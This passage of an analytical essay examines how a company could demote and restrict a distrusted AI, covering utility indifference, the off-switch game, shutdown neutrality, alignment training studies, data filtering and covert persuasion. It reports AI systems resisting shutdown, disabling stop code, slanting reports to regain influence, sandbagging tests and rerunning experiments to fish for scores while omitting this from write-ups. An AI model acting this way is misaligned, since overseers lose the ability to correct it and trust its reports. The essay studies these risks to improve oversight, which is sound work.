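where N is the value the AI expects from normal work if nobody presses, and S is the value it expects from shutting down if somebody does. In this example N − S is 80, so the AI expects 100 either way. Soares and colleagues proved that such an AI shuts down after a press. Before that, it won't accept even a tiny loss in its normal work to change the chance of one.

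An AI corrected in this way also won't accept a tiny loss to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an AI that writes the control software for heavy machinery on a building site. Suppose that leaving out the code that stops the machines saves effort worth 1, but lowers the value of a shutdown from 20 to −1,000. N, the value the AI expects if nobody presses the button, rises from 100 to 101. The correction added if someone does press it rises to 1,101, which brings the value of a shutdown up to 101 as well. The AI leaves the code out because it then expects 101 whether or not anyone presses the button, and would expect only 100 if it included the code.

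The AI can also gain by "managing the news". Its score depends only on how well things go when nobody presses the button, so it does better if the button is pressed whenever things go badly. In the paper's example, a coin toss is worth 10 to the AI if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Just watching the toss is worth 5. But if the AI builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, so the AI values the toss with the arm in place at 10.

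Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about hypothetical cases might stop the AI from managing the news, but they found its lack of incentive to keep the button working harder to fix. A later proposal, *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), converts any goal into one that accepts updates. According to the paper, the resulting AI neither causes nor prevents a button press, and an extension deals with new agents the AI creates.

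### The off-switch game

An AI might also want people to keep the off switch because they know something it doesn't. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses a model in which an AI tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. The AI can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while the person decides whether to stop it.

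Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and the person knows which.

| The AI's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Defer to a person who never errs | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Deferring is best for the AI because the person will stop the action only if it is bad. The AI therefore has no reason to disable the switch, even though it thinks the action is probably good.

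People make mistakes, though. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability e in either case, deferring is worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

At e = 0.4, deferring is worth 2, the same as acting at once. Above 0.4, the AI does better by bypassing the person. If she decided by tossing a coin, for example, deferring would be worth only 1.

The limit of 0.4 is also the AI's chance of being wrong. The two are equal whenever the possible gain and loss are equal and the AI leans towards acting, so a more confident AI tolerates less human error. If it is 95% sure that the action is good, it stops deferring to anyone who errs more than 5% of the time. If it is certain, it defers only to a person who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that when people are imperfectly rational, an AI will leave the off switch alone only if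 it is uncertain. Bypassing the person is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the child an off switch.

Developers can't solve the problem just by making the AI less sure of itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that an AI with more doubt than the evidence justifies produces less value, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. An AI that ranks 200 research projects would be close to useless if it had to ask a person about every comparison.

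The result also depends on the AI already trying to serve the person, which *Corrigibility Transformation* calls a difficult open problem. Soares and colleagues had raised a related objection a year earlier. Suppose programmers tell an AI to maximise people's internal satisfaction and expect to correct it by complaining. The AI might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people better, and so learn from their reports, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people, because it has no doubt that satisfaction is the right goal.

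Better information can also weaken the AI's reason to defer. In the model, the person is the AI's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that an AI with other sources might disable the switch and learn more before deciding whether to act. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites later work in which private information leads even aligned agents to resist shutdown. The company's AI has much private information, since it has read all 200 proposals and the executives have read twelve summaries.

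### An AI that does not care how long it runs

The philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the shutdown problem as that of designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to cause or prevent the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. His proposed solution, as Clark notes, needs no uncertainty about goals. Thorstad (2026) explains and criticises it in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*.

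Thornley proves that these demands conflict for a wide class of agents. An agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button is not pressed will reliably try to prevent the press, and an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if the button is pressed will try to cause it. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent does not object to tampering with the button in itself.

One response is to give the AI the less dangerous preference. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an AI that wants people to shut it down, so that if it escaped their control, it would switch itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had objected that such an AI would have a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down. The proposal's defenders think this problem is not so serious.

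Thornley instead proposes an agent with no preference about how long it runs. It could prefer one course of events to another only if both lasted equally long. For example, it could prefer collecting three coins in an hour to collecting two, but it would have no preference between running for an hour and running for a day, however many coins it could collect in the day. So it would have no reason to prolong its own operation.

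Thorstad describes an experiment in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents this way in simple games on a grid. The agents collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewarded them for choosing each length equally often, and for collecting as many coins as possible in a game of whatever length they chose. The agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

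Thorstad objects that the measure of usefulness leaves out some lost performance, because it compares an agent only with the best possible performance in a game of the same length. Suppose a short game offers one coin and a long game offers 99. An ordinary agent would always extend the game and collect 99. A perfectly neutral agent would extend it half the time and average 50, but would still get the maximum usefulness score. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge this gap in the measure. Thorstad calls this kind of loss a safety tax and doubts that it is worth accepting before anyone has shown that AI systems would otherwise resist shutdown in the cases that matter.

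Thorstad also thinks Thornley's theorem leaves out how a request to stop can change an agent's preferences. His dog prefers eating something disgusting to leaving it alone, but drops it when told to. A request can change an AI's preferences too, because the AI may care about respecting it and because it is evidence that the action is bad. For the AI that gave its action a 0.6 chance of being good, an objection lowers that chance to about 0.27 if people object to 80% of bad actions and 20% of good ones. The expected value of going ahead is then about −4.5, so the AI has reason to stop.

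This works only if the AI cares to some extent about what people want. Thorstad argues that those who predict a catastrophe have to defend the assumption that it doesn't care at all. A budget dispute is harder for him because the executives in the example can't say what went wrong with the rankings, so the AI learns little from their doubts. There is also no risk of disaster that would lead it to give them the benefit of the doubt.

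### When the AI keeps working

A demoted AI will still be asked some questions that bear on its own position. The executives may ask what it would cost to hire people to rank the projects, or how well the new plan has performed. An AI could accept the demotion and later slant its answers to such questions. To accept a loss of influence, it must also refrain from steering later decisions about its role.

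Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the technique as a switch between any two goals, with shutdown as one case. To apply it to a demotion, the company could try to build a switch from writing a good annual plan to answering each question accurately, and correct the AI's utility function so that it had no preference between the two goals. But the executives will go on to decide whether to extend the demotion, relax it or replace the AI, and its answers will influence each decision. In settings with many steps, Soares and colleagues note, the correction needs separate terms for every possible history up to that point. The AI would also be as careless about preparing for its demotion as it was about the button, since it would have no reason beforehand to spend even a minute on records that would let a person take over the budget.

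The off-switch game's argument for accepting demotion holds only while the AI thinks people decide well. Suppose the AI is 90% sure that a battery project is good, again worth +10 if good and −10 if bad, and expects the executives to misjudge such projects 20% of the time. On average, deferring is worth 7 and acting at once is worth 8. After the demotion the AI can no longer act on its own, but exaggerating the project's merits would also be worth 8 if that guaranteed approval. An AI trying to benefit the company could therefore mislead its executives. Demotion might make this more likely, since the AI may expect more mistakes from people who no longer have its help with the rankings.

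Thornley's proposal hardly applies to demotion. A demoted AI may run as long as one that controls the budget, and an agent of this kind can still strongly prefer one course of events to another of the same length. Developers could instead try to remove its preferences between different amounts of influence. But while a designer can count time steps, an AI's influence changes a little with every answer it gives, so it is hard to see how one would sort the possibilities into groups with equal influence. An AI that could not compare possibilities with different amounts of influence might also have no basis for choosing between a helpful answer and a useless one.

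*Corrigibility Transformation* mentions a requirement from Carey and Everitt (2023) that an AI should keep people informed enough to ask for a shutdown when one would be beneficial. This requirement fits demotion better. A demoted AI should likewise give the executives whatever they need to judge its role, including evidence against itself. The ban on manipulation in Soares and colleagues' list already implies much of this, but developers cannot dependably enforce that ban through indifference, uncertainty or neutrality about running time.

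### What training has achieved

Developers train today's language models on examples and rewards, rather than building them around formulas like these, and hope that the trained behaviour carries over to new situations. Clark cites the researcher Paul Christiano's suggestion that rewarding deference and penalising attempts to avoid shutdown could make corrigibility a stable trait. Biyani and colleagues found that recent models obey nearly all stop orders they can verify, but a demotion may be unlike anything in a model's training.

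How much that matters depends on what a model learns. Thorstad discusses a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar, which assumes that training does not limit what an agent wants in new situations. Every goal that fits the training is then equally likely, and Krakovna and Kramar can construct new situations in which most of those goals favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad replies that modern systems learn general features of situations, so one that has learned not to take other people's goats and garden snakes will probably not take their albino snake, even if training never included one. By the same reasoning, a model that has learned to accept shutdown should have some tendency to accept demotion.

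The most detailed evidence on this comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study that compared ways of training older Claude models. The tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as sabotaging research. Claude Sonnet 4 used such means in 22% of cases. Training it on about 10,000 transcripts in which an AI resisted a very similar temptation lowered the rate only to 15%. When the transcripts also included the AI's reasoning about its ethics and values, the rate fell to about 3%.

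Kutasov and colleagues got an even better result by training on conversations in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice. These conversations looked much less like the test, but they worked as well as the largest set of test-like transcripts while using a twenty-eighth as much data. They also improved the model's behaviour in a separate automated audit. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. As the last step in preparing the conversations, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's published statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the rate was 19%.

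Models also improved after training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. A large set of these lowered the rate of misbehavior on one test from 65% to 19%, and in a related experiment the benefit of constitutional documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Still, the training doesn't seem to cover every identity the model might adopt. Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, and trained models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

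Seven months later, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies the internal workings of models, was less hopeful. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on dilemmas like those in the test corrected behaviour on the test but did not improve results in the separate audits. They present their better methods as only part of a solution. Anthropic had used those methods on every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onwards, but some later models still broke into real systems during the cybersecurity exercises of 2026. Anthropic attributed this partly to a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. A demoted AI determined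 to finish the annual plan could have the same willingness without disliking oversight.

Other results are mixed. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored much the same on realistic tests as models trained on documents about badly behaved AI. Effects did appear on tests that closely resembled the documents, but they tended to vanish after the models learned to reason. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Two models given the same final alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which statement of values their earlier training documents discussed. Differences in the documents and in the training that followed may explain some of the disagreement.

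Training seems to generalise better when developers know exactly which fault they want to remove. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents devised training methods against ten such faults, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But each of these faults already had a public test, and nobody has an equally good test for whether an AI will give honest answers about its own role for a year after losing its influence.

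Checking whether the training has worked may also become harder. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. If a model reasons more internally, a company that reads its written reasoning is less likely to distinguish an AI that accepts its demotion from one that is waiting for a chance to regain influence. The forum post *Returning to ARC* describes present tools for controlling how models generalise as very crude. Its author guesses there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will fail before AI becomes broadly superhuman.

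### Disagreeing with a restriction

A model can accept oversight and still think a particular restriction is a mistake. Kutasov and colleagues used written instructions to produce good answers for training, so they had to decide what the model should do in that case. The most effective instruction told the model to oppose deception, to say clearly when it found a rule unjust, and to argue loudly for changing it, but to leave the final decision to humans by default. This instruction was a prompt for an experiment, not a passage from Claude's constitution.

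In a fictional test, the operators of one model trained on the advice conversations planned to decommission it. The model considered raising concerns about the rushed timetable, noted that the company's leaders had approved the decision through a proper process, and chose to comply. It reasoned that a conflict with its own goals did not entitle it to resist by unethical means.

An AI that followed the instruction after a demotion would tell the executives why it thought they were wrong and then answer their questions honestly. But arguing forcefully is also a way to influence a decision. If every cost estimate came with a paragraph on why the AI should regain control of the budget, the executives would be getting recommendations again, from a system that could repeat its case thousands of times. The company could give the AI a set occasion to object, such as the six-month review, and ask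 it to leave its own role out of other answers.

Forbidding all objections would be unwise, because the AI may be right. If it notices that the new plan counts the same savings twice, the executives need to know before the review. Other objections will be less clear. A warning that the people now ranking the projects are making mistakes the AI would have caught could be useful information, an attempt to get its old job back, or both.

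## Restricting an AI's capacity for research

A company that gives the AI a set occasion to object must still decide what the AI may work on the rest of the time. Suppose that a month after the demotion, the company's research division asks to have the AI back, but just for running experiments and analysing data. Research can help the AI regain influence without anyone restoring its permissions, though the executives might see little risk because it would still have no say in the budget.

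### How research restores influence

The quickest way for an AI to regain influence is through its findings. If it tests a new battery and reports that it lasts longer than the old one, the executives may fund batteries without ever asking for a recommendation. The report can mislead them without containing a false number. Suppose the new battery is no better than the old one, and random error in the tests has a standard deviation of 2 points. The best of ten tests will then come out about 3 points too high on average. If the AI reports only that test, the executives may fund the new battery because they think it is better.

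Work on successor models takes longer to have an effect, but the effect could last longer. Suppose the company is training a replacement to rank next year's projects, and has the old AI write practice examples and grade the answers. If the old AI gives slightly higher marks to answers that favour batteries, the replacement may learn the same preference and bring it to the job the old AI lost. This could happen without the old AI planning it, because a bias left over from its own training would also affect its grading.

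Developers already use one model to train another. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped to train a smaller model, Luna, and that OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks. OpenAI's 81-page system card, which describes its models and their safety tests, does not mention Sol's part in the training. Tracing a bias back through several generations of models would require better records.

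Research can also make the AI more capable. The company's AI might write a program that searches the project archive more thoroughly, or find a way to train itself further on past budget decisions. Its permissions would stay the same, but its knowledge advantage over the executives would grow, which would add to its real authority. Greater ability would also make an unauthorised attempt to regain influence more likely to succeed.

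### Stunting and its dilemma

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses such restrictions as "stunting", which means limiting an AI's intellectual abilities or its access to information. For example, a developer could run the AI on slow hardware or give it facts about only one field. Bostrom argues that an AI with too few restrictions may still be clever enough to find a way to make itself more intelligent, while one with too many is just ordinary software. Even if one developer severely stunts its AI, others may still build a dangerous one.

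Withholding information may achieve less than it seems to, because facts about one subject reveal something about others. Bostrom suggests that a superintelligence with data only about peptide chemistry could infer a lot about the instruments that produced the data and the society that built them. The company's AI would need far less intelligence to guess which project is ahead if the executives block its access to the budget files and then ask it twenty questions in a month about desalination plants.

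How much safety a company gets for each bit of lost usefulness depends on what it restricts.

| Means | What it prevents at the company | What stays possible |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving material out of training | The AI answers from memory on the missing subject | It reads about the subject in the archive, or works some of it out |
| Removing knowledge after training | The AI recalls what developers removed | It relearns the material, often quickly |
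| Limiting computing power | The AI runs large experiments or trains models | It analyses experiments that other people ran |
| Using narrow systems instead | One system compares all 200 projects | Each system makes errors, or slants results, in its own field |
| Keeping the AI out of AI research | It shapes its successor or improves itself | It produces findings about batteries |

The company can apply most of these restrictions to the AI it already has, but leaving material out of training requires training a new model.

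### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text from which they had filtered material related to biological weapons. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The filter flagged every document that contained at least two terms from a list. The stricter version discarded everything it flagged, about 8% of the documents in the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small model reread the flagged documents from the final phase and kept those it classified as harmless. The filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

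The filtered models knew much less about the excluded material and did about as well as the unfiltered model on other subjects. They also resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the missing material. Unlearning, which suppresses such knowledge in a finished model, can usually be reversed in several hundred steps. The main alternative to filtering, circuit breaking, scrambles a finished model's internal processing of a subject, but even harmless further training on Wikipedia text quickly undid it.

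In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and, at intervals during training, also trained the model to get worse at predicting such text. A model with a billion parameters then needed more than 20 times as much retraining as it did after filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered one. Filtering may also work better on larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced performance on the excluded subject more in larger models, although the largest had only 1.8 billion parameters.

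None of this stops an AI from using what it reads. When O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a passage that contained the answer, the models used it well. Circuit breaking helped against this, but no combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied passage together. So keeping battery research out of a model's training would give the company little protection if the model could search the archive. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a developer who keeps control of the model can benefit from this by storing sensitive knowledge in a separate database and opening it only for trusted users. The company could similarly give the model the files for one question at a time.

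It is harder to say what the company would want to leave out. An AI that slants a cost estimate uses arithmetic, accounting and some sense of how executives read reports, but honest work needs these too. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Riedl, 2026) traced which parts of the training text most influenced a model's answers, and found that reasoning about people and reasoning about science drew on different parts. Making the model forget topics that influenced one kind of reasoning, such as literature for social reasoning, damaged that reasoning more than making it forget randomly chosen text. A developer might therefore be able to build a research assistant that is good at chemistry and poor at judging people. That could make the assistant less persuasive, but it could still falsify a cost estimate, which takes little insight into people.

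### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

The Chinese company Moonshot tried to limit a skill in a far larger model. Its Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and modify it, and Moonshot can't recall it. Before the release, Moonshot took cyberattack material out of the training text and the practice tasks but kept general coding skills, according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

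| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained with the cyberattack material | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the cuts, K3.1 Pro would have gained 57.2 points over its predecessor, and they removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has since tested the released model on simulated computer networks. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it is the first open-weight model to match the hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos 5 had in June.

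Filtering may have worked better for O'Brien and colleagues partly because they did it from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much further training, so leaving material out of that training could not erase anything K3 already knew. The kind of ability probably matters too. O'Brien and colleagues mostly tested factual knowledge, and a model can't easily deduce an obscure fact about a virus from general principles. But someone who understands software well can work out much of how to break it.

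Research capacity looks more like hacking in this respect. It consists largely of general skills, such as reading closely, writing code and designing experiments. A developer who filtered those out would be left with the useless system Bostrom describes. Leaving out a subject can slow an AI's research on it, but the Moonshot result gives little reason to expect much more.

### Limits on computing power and on the kind of work

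A limit on computing power restricts how much an AI can try, but doesn't reduce its skills. OpenRSI, a project that is building tests for AI research agents, lists sample tasks in model development that take between about 5,800 and 20,900 hours per run on an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip. The largest task would take a hundred of these chips almost nine days. If the company allowed its AI 500 chip-hours a month, the AI could not train a successor on that scale. But retraining an existing model takes much less computing. Each of O'Brien and colleagues' attempts to restore the missing knowledge took 17 hours on two newer chips, or 34 chip-hours, so the same allowance would cover fourteen attempts. An AI that only reanalyses the battery team's old test data might need no more than an ordinary laptop.

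The company could also replace its AI with several narrow systems. One program might predict how battery materials age and another might estimate building costs. Neither could draft an annual plan, so neither could steer the whole budget. But the executives would then have no system to compare proposals across fields, which is the job they gave the AI because nobody had time to read all 200.

A narrow system may also be easier to extend than its developers intended. Evo 2 is a model trained on genomes, and its developers left out those of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* describes how further training on the excluded genomes improved some of the risky abilities. Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have done without the filter, so the improvement doesn't show how much of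 the protection was lost.

A rule that keeps an AI out of AI research has to cover many different kinds of work. The research organisation Epoch AI has divided such research into more than sixty tasks, and rates each from 0 to 5 for how far AI already automates it. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) describes how engineers increasingly have AI systems write code, write the tests for it and check it. If the company forbade its AI only to design models, the AI might still write the test that determines which version of its successor goes into use. A rule that covered every such task would close that gap, but it would also restrict ordinary software work, which routinely involves writing tests and checking code.

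### How much research AI can do unaided

How much a company gives up by imposing these limits depends on how much research an AI can do. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes Epoch AI's test of whether models could make a discovery in machine learning. The researchers chose a recent training method in which a model learns from its own mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the method to invent something as good, and gave each 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access.

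GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for how much Sol's method slowed training, and it seems to have relied on older techniques. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Some newer models' training data probably included the human method, yet they still fell short of it, so the difficulty was partly in carrying out an idea and not only in having one.

Kirgis and colleagues took two broader research questions from unpublished papers, gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, and had researchers who wrote those papers grade the results. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional chip time for experiments. The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the graders gave the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear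 rejections.

The agents failed mostly because of poor judgement. They abandoned their most ambitious ideas within ten hours because of small, weak tests, and never fundamentally changed course after that. When reviews pointed out flaws in the design, they added caveats instead of redesigning the study. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, so a tighter budget would have done very little to restrict them. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had done the work.

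The two studies found different things about honesty. In Epoch AI's test, both models reran nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, which is like reporting the best of ten battery tests. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol's report left them out. Kirgis and colleagues found no hidden or misrepresented results, and their agents dropped attractive claims when the evidence didn't support them. The difference may come from the tasks, since Epoch AI gave its models a score to beat. The risk for the company is that a model too weak to make a discovery could still exaggerate its results.

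These results may not hold for long. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including two of the strongest available, on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. But in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also report that these abilities are getting harder to measure. An AI can also speed up work without finishing a project alone. The acceleration that METR estimated at Anthropic came from people and AI systems working together.

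A company also learns less from testing a system it distrusts. Carlsmith warns of "sandbagging", in which an AI deliberately does badly on a test of its abilities. An AI that expected a good score to bring tighter restrictions would have a reason to sandbag.

### Excluding a distrusted system or using it under limits

Someone at the company has to go through two years of rankings to find out why they favoured projects that needed the AI's help. The AI could do this fastest, but it may also have the most reason to give a wrong answer. Developers who want to study and check advanced AI systems face the same problem on a larger scale.

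One argument for excluding the AI is that its help may save less time than it seems to. Suppose an analysis takes a researcher ten hours. If checking the AI's version takes six hours, and one version in four is so poor that the researcher has to redo the analysis, using the AI takes 6 + ¼ × 10 = 8.5 hours on average, which saves an hour and a half. If checking takes eight hours, the average rises to 10.5 hours, and the researcher would be faster without the AI. Owen and Bye make a similar point about their agents: the researchers had to check every result because the agents' reports were misleading.

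Mistakes in this kind of research can also spread. A flawed test for the company's next AI could affect every decision that system makes, whereas an error in a battery study affects one project. Carlsmith distinguishes trusted labour, which people can assume isn't secretly working against them, from untrusted labour, which might be. He thinks relying on untrusted AI systems to help oversee a superintelligence would be "extremely dicey". Those systems might cooperate with the superintelligence in ways that people couldn't recognise. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that automating AI research could make it harder for people to understand or control what comes next, while competition gives companies a reason to leave people out.

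Yet Carlsmith doesn't think people can manage without AI help. A superintelligence is by definition far better than people at every intellectual task, so stunting one to make it safe would mean it was no longer a superintelligence. The other safeguards would probably need superhuman work to design and run. He would prefer to get that work from systems people can trust, or to build up to it using weaker and more specialised ones. He sees most promise in AI systems too weak to overpower humanity under existing safeguards but strong enough to improve those safeguards greatly. AI can already do some useful work of this kind, such as devising the training methods in Chen, Wen and Kirchner's study.

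Excluding the AI from research would also prevent the company from learning how the AI behaves when a result could restore its influence.

One compromise is to use a distrusted system mainly as a critic. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, the agents had a separate copy of the model review their drafts. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts later found. Both papers were bad, so this doesn't show that it could recognise a good one. But a specific criticism is often much easier to check than a whole study. For example, an accountant could confirm a double-counted saving in minutes. The executives could act on the errors the system finds, once somebody has confirmed them, and give no weight to its approval.

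Even accurate criticism can bias a decision if the AI chooses where to look. An AI that favours batteries could report ten real errors in the desalination proposal and ignore ten in the battery proposal, and every item on its list would prove correct when checked. Before using that list to compare the two projects, the executives would need someone else to examine the battery proposal just as closely.

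## How people might hand the influence back

The restriction allows the AI to list real errors, but such a list could still sway the budget. After the demotion, the staff have the same work to do and less help with it. Much of the AI's lost influence could return as they use permitted answers to make decisions the AI is no longer supposed to shape. This could happen without anyone breaking a rule or the AI wanting its influence back.

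### How a restriction wears away

Suppose an analyst at the company now ranks the 200 projects. The analyst may ask the AI what project A would cost, since that is a narrow question, and then ask the same about the other 199. Sorting the answers takes a minute and produces a ranking in the analyst's name in which every figure came from the AI.

Asking the AI to shorten a forty-page proposal to one page also looks like clerical work, but it gives the AI back some control over what the executives see.

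Meanwhile, the staff may become less able to manage without the AI. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues that institutions that see human judgement as an expensive bottleneck will rationally remove it, until people lack the expertise to contest AI systems' decisions. The decline can start before the AI takes over any work, when people stop building skills that they expect AI to make unnecessary. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this "anticipatory disinvestment" in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The company might put off hiring anyone to rank projects because it expects to give that job back to the AI after the six-month review. Both papers offer arguments rather than measurements, so they don't show how fast skills decline. But as the executives come to know less about the projects, real authority moves back to the AI.

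Exceptions add up too. Suppose the executives allow ten a month, each for a good reason, such as a manager's illness or an urgent deadline. If they forget to end one in five, the AI has 24 standing permissions after a year. Because the permissions were granted one at a time, nobody has reviewed the total.

All of this could happen with an AI that has no interest in its own position. It becomes an attempt to regain influence if the AI encourages the process, for instance by exaggerating how hard a task would be for people, or by writing summaries that make sense only with its further help. The company could compare the AI's answers with those of an unrelated system. If staff would depend just as much on the other system, the cause is probably the workload, and the company can hire people or drop some of the work. If the AI's errors consistently make its help look more necessary, the company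 also has to stop relying on its answers, whether the AI intends the errors or they result from a bias it acquired in training.

### A ban that staff were slow to carry out

The US Department of Defense met this kind of reluctance when it banned Claude. Anthropic had refused to let anyone use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons, and the department demanded the right to use them in all lawful cases, according to Fortune (2026). President Trump gave agencies six months to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk.

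Reuters' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Anthropic's Claude* (2026) describes what happened over the next few weeks. One official said that staff were complying because nobody wanted to end their career over it, and some were doing by hand in Excel what Claude had done. But others were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still building automated tasks with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, hoping the two sides would settle before the deadline. Contractors were considering how to remove Claude so that they could bring it back quickly. Certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months, longer than the whole phase-out.

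Most of these people spoke anonymously, and the article covers too short a period to show how many eventually complied. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the ban in September. The dispute was about Anthropic's terms, so staff had no particular reason to distrust Claude's answers, and nothing in the March article suggests that Claude did anything to stay in use. Staff liked it and had built other software around it.

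The company's staff would have at least one reason to comply that the Pentagon's staff lacked, since the AI's rankings really were skewed. But an analyst with a deadline may find that reason weak. Before the demotion, it would help to list everything that depends on the AI and to have a replacement ready for at least the most important items.

### Whether an AI could talk people round

An AI could also try to change people's minds. The best recent test of covert persuasion is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), for which Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla built their own chatbot service. First, 3,160 registered voters from three US states used the service for four weeks to get accustomed to it. For the next eight weeks, some of them used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment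 to everyone. It was to do so only when the subject came up naturally, and at most once per conversation. The others used the ordinary version, and at the end some of them had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
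| Shift in support for a monthly payment of $1,500, in percentage points | 1 | 21 |

The covert effect was barely distinguishable from zero. One reason is that the chatbot had few chances to mention basic income. Even after the researchers added an economics story and suggested topics to create more chances, 40% of the people in the covert group never saw it mentioned. The effect was also small among people who did receive a covert argument, at an estimated 0.068 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Those arguments were short, with a median of 54 words naming the policy, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

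People in the covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it, although their actual use did not measurably fall.

The company's situation differs from the study's in ways that could matter a great deal. Only 1.8% of conversations on the researchers' service concerned economic problems, whereas a demoted AI would constantly answer questions about projects and costs, so it would have many more opportunities for influence. It could also slant the figures themselves, which the chatbot was not instructed to do. On the other hand, executives who have already found a bias should be harder to persuade than people who trust their chatbot. Velez and colleagues chose an issue on which few people have firm opinions, so even their open conversation may overstate how much an AI could change an executive's view of the annual plan. Their results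 may also understate what a determined developer could achieve, because the researchers kept the covert version restrained and did not train it to persuade. The participants also knew that they were in a study and that they might see persuasive material.

If the results carry over at all, the riskiest moment may be the review where the executives invite the AI to argue for its old job. Earlier research that Velez and colleagues cite found that long conversations full of information persuade best. The company could ask the AI for a short written statement instead, and have someone check its claims before the executives read it. Persuasion can also affect what people do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured behaviour, including responses to petitions, and found sizable effects.

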